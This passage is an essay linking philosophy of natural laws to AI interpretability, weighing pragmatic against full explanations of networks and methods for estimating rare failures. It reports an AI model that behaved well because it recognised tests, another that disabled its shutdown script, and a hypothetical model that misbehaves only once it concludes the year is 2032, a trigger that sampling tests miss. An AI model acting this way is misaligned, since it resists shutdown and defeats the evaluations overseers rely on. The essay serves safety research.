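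The transformers that find the largest of four numbers come closest to the last row. Gross and colleagues worked directly from the weights and covered every possible input, so the explanation cannot fail unnoticed on an untested one. "The head attends most to the largest number and copies it" is only approximately true, because the other numbers also get some attention. But the researchers calculated how much this matters and still proved that the transformers are usually right. They could not explain how the weights carry out the copying, so the claim describes the mechanism only at the level of the head.

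## Should the purpose of an explanation decide how much error it may have?

Nothing in a network determines how much error an explanation may contain before it stops describing the mechanism. A teacher could reasonably accept more error than an engineer who has to prevent accidents. If so, the right balance between simplicity and faithfulness depends on what the explanation is for. Some philosophers defend a similar view of the laws of nature.

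### Laws for creatures with limited minds

Lewis's best system is an efficient summary of everything that happens. As Dorst points out in *Does the Best System Need the Past Hypothesis?*, such a summary might well include the average size of galaxies and the total number of particles. These facts are of little use to people finding their way around the world, just as knowing the total number of left turns in a maze helps you less than knowing which way to turn from where you are. So it isn't clear why scientists should look for the best summary. Dorst proposes that the laws of nature belong to the best predictive system, which lets people work out a great deal from the little they can observe.

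Jaag and Loew base their account on the limits of embodied creatures, which never know the exact state of the world and can't store or process unlimited information. Useful laws must therefore give roughly right answers from incomplete and slightly wrong data. The laws of physics usually do, except in chaotic systems. If a constant force acts on a ball, a 1-millimetre error in its starting position leads to a 1-millimetre error in its final position.

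This standard excludes Hall's phony constant, the single number that encodes the position, mass and charge of every particle. Someone who knew its first thousand digits might know only the first digit of each of a thousand particles' masses. By contrast, an approximate value of Newton's gravitational constant gives approximately correct forces. The number w, which packs together all of GPT-2 small's weights, fails the standard for the same reason as the phony constant, since we could learn almost nothing about what the network does from its first thousand digits.

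The philosopher Michael Hicks argues that because people can observe only parts of the universe, laws must be roughly right about many small systems, such as the solar system, when we treat each one as isolated. Jaag and Loew reply that people also need to know when they can safely treat a system as isolated. Newton's laws provide that information, since they imply that the pull of most objects near a rock on Earth is negligible but that the pull of an extremely massive one would not be. Researchers who isolate a circuit need the same kind of guidance, and an average faithfulness score doesn't provide it.

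### Useful because they are laws?

Friend (2022), in *The Humean pragmatic turn and the case for revisionary best systems accounts*, accepts that laws are useful and that people value simplicity and strength for practical reasons, but denies that any further practical virtues help to make something a law. The issue is whether laws are useful because they are laws or are laws because they are useful, which resembles a question Socrates asks in Plato's *Euthyphro*.

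One of the virtues Dorst names is locality, meaning that what happens in a place depends only on what is nearby. Local laws are useful to us because we rarely know what is happening far away. But in a world where distant events affected each other directly, creatures might be able to sense faraway events, and a preference for local laws would make prediction harder. Friend concludes that locality is useful to us because our laws are local, so its usefulness can't be what makes them laws.

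This is a good argument against a fixed list of virtues but a weaker one against Jaag and Loew, who ask only that laws be useful to limited creatures. Laws about distant events could meet that standard in Friend's imagined world. Friend finds it hard to imagine a world where tolerance for errors would be unhelpful, so for that virtue he borrows an example from the philosopher James Woodward. Suppose an exact law F connects two quantities but is too complex for anyone to understand, while a simple law G connects rough summaries of them. If either is a fundamental law, it is surely F. Friend adds that physicists often seek knowledge with no practical use. For example, the LIGO observatory, which detects gravitational waves, cost over a billion dollars.

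Dorst could reply that Friend still has to explain why anyone should look for the laws. Friend answers that people want to understand the world, and that simplicity and strength already make a system good for prediction.

For a neural network, the forward pass corresponds to F, and the only dispute is over which shorter description to use. Even if Friend's objection is right about physics, practical aims could still guide that choice.

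### Judging explanations by results

Interpretability researchers have a similar dispute. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models, chosen because solving them would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe.

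The team drew this lesson partly from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had been trying to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but could not say what a lower error would allow anyone to do. They now ask, "What error do we need?" They learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. But the features were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

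Their main example of success comes from Anthropic. When researchers there tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood very little of what was happening inside the model, but they had shown that the 0% was misleading. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

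Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

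Success on a task can still be misleading. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and miss every strategic lie. The team also acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an intervention has removed a model's awareness of being tested or changed its behaviour in some other way. Telling the two apart requires some understanding of what the intervention does.

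One critic of the programme doubts that anyone can plan important discoveries this way, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do. It also counts a successful prediction about a model as a proxy task, so researchers in the programme can still aim for understanding.

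### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives little information, and together they can mislead. A debugger, which shows what the program is doing as it runs, can expose several false assumptions at once. This matters most when very different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, as with a model that behaves well only to avoid suspicion.

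He also argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. Someone who repairs software by changing settings until it works has no idea when it will break again, but knowing why the repair works would give them a better chance of predicting which changes would undo it.

Gao wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads have 1,664 channels in all, 64 in each. Gao and his colleagues trained new models designed to have sparse circuits, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Their test was also somewhat stricter, because they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training text rather than just over prompts for the task.

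This is impressive, but a simple circuit in a new model doesn't explain an old one. In Lewis's terms, the researchers made nature kinder by building a model that is easier to explain. Gao thinks they could probably extend the method to existing models. He admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of faithfulness that researchers can devise. He takes this as a reason to work towards passing those tests, whereas Google DeepMind would judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks.

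One reader objected that full understanding is impossible because no person could hold all the detail a model has learned. The reader argued that answering one question at a time doesn't avoid this problem, since a perfect answer would have to rule out any hidden structure in the model that could make it wrong. If Gao would accept answers that are merely well supported, the reader saw little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic. The reader still wanted researchers to pursue much of this work, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to future systems.

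Results from small networks support some of this caution, since researchers have not managed to fully explain even AlgZoo's network of 432 weights. ARC is still pursuing the ambitious goal. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations that can detect misalignment "an ambitious bet".

### Wrong once in 10,000

Suppose a chatbot answers 99.99% of queries safely. The rule "it answers safely" is short and almost always right, but it is wrong about 1,000 in every ten million queries. A student learning how the chatbot works can ignore those cases. But if the chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon in those cases, they are the ones a safety engineer cares about, and the rule is wrong about all of them.

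Now suppose that another rule of the same length predicts dangerous answers to 101,000 of the ten million queries, including the 1,000 that really get one:

| Rule | Accuracy | Dangerous answers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always answers safely | 99.99% | 1,000 | 0 |
| It answers safely except on 101,000 queries | 99% | 0 | 100,000 |

The second rule makes 100 times as many errors, but it is still better for anyone who thinks missing a dangerous answer is worse than 100 false alarms. Two people who agree on every number in the table can therefore choose different rules.

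Counting bits doesn't settle the choice, because it ignores how much each error matters. Listing 1,000 exceptions among ten million queries takes about 14,700 bits, whether the exceptions are harmless slips or instructions for a weapon. If we instead count each query with a dangerous answer 10,000 times as much as one with a harmless answer, the first rule's accuracy falls to 50% and the second's rises to 99.5%. Someone has to choose these weights, which express the purpose of the explanation.

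The purpose also affects how much testing is enough. A random sample of 10,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous answers. The engineer would need about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Failures nobody has seen

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) discusses failures too rare to find by sampling, such as those with probabilities below one in a billion when researchers can run only a billion tests. These failures matter because a change in circumstances can make them common. For example, a model might behave well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent model might notice other inconsistencies and realise the articles were fake.

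Someone looking inside the model might find the check itself. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different clue about the year, such as the president's name, and the model misbehaves only when all three are active. If each is active on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, all three are active together on one input in a billion. In a million tests, each neuron would be active about 1,000 times, but the three would almost certainly never be active together. But in 2032, all the clues would appear at once, and the model would routinely misbehave.

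An explanation of the model's average performance could leave out this combination with almost no loss of accuracy. ARC wants to use explanations to verify that networks won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. It has suggested that researchers first find the best explanation of the network's average performance, then adapt it to the rare event, much as developers fine-tune a general model for a special task. The adapted explanation would need extra bits only for the changes.

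Small changes may not be enough, though. Hilton's team studied transformers with one to four layers and tried to estimate how often a randomly chosen token, such as "tree", would get the highest score. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the network. The team first described the scores with a bell curve, which fitted typical scores but not extreme ones. They did better by splitting the scores from each run into two parts and combining every first part with every second part, so 1,000 runs gave a million combinations. This beat ordinary sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the token did better still.

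Several results from 2026 also favour practical methods:

- *Tail risks.* In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Without the alteration, 500 samples would contain an average of 0.05 harmful answers.
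- *Events in stages.* *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities as low as one in a billion by dividing a rare event into stages. Nine stages with a probability of one in ten each, for example, give one in a billion.
- *Promising beginnings.* Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift their samples towards unfinished texts that seem likely to end in the rare event. They judge this from the model's internal representations.

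None of these methods requires a full account of how the model produces the failure, so they are good evidence that partial knowledge can be enough to measure a known kind of risk. They are less reassuring about the model whose failure is triggered by the year 2032, because testers may not know which inputs to try.

An ambitious explanation might help a model learn to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred during training. To do this, Wu and colleagues, who estimated the average outputs of random networks from their weights, suggest training models on such estimates instead of on sampled errors. But their method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, so this remains a hope.

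### Can people with different aims disagree?

Suppose a teacher says that GPT-2 small's mechanism for identifying indirect objects is Wang and colleagues' 26 heads. A safety engineer says that it is Zhang and colleagues' larger circuit, because it reproduces most of the network's errors. The two seem to disagree, since they are talking about the same network and each appears to deny what the other says. So "the mechanism" doesn't seem to mean just the explanation that best serves the speaker's purpose. If it did, both would be right and they wouldn't disagree, like Sider's two subcultures, which use "cool song" for different music.

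Jaag and Loew face a milder version of this problem. They reply that the laws are not up to us, because every creature we know of has the same general limits, whatever it wants or believes. This reply doesn't work for explanations of networks. The teacher and the engineer have much the same limits but different aims, and ARC's explanations need not suit human limits at all.

Jaag and Loew's other reply, which is more helpful, is that our limits help to determine which facts count as laws, but not the content of those laws. Similarly, a purpose can determine which facts about a network belong in an explanation without changing those facts. The teacher and the engineer can agree on how many of the network's errors each circuit reproduces. The teacher was wrong to call the 26 heads "the mechanism", because the errors these heads fail to reproduce have a known structure. But the teacher could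 truthfully say that the heads produce most of the right answers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further, arguing that networks contain explanations for researchers to extract and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. One can accept the second claim without the first. A researcher's purpose may influence which prompts and interventions they use to measure the fit, but once those are chosen, the result doesn't depend on the purpose.

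Choosing an explanation to use is therefore different from deciding whether it is true. If students already know about matrices, that is a good reason to teach them the matrix account of group multiplication, but it is not evidence that the network multiplies matrices. Likewise, a teacher can leave the chatbot's 1,000 dangerous answers out of a lesson, but it would be false to tell a student that the chatbot never gives one.
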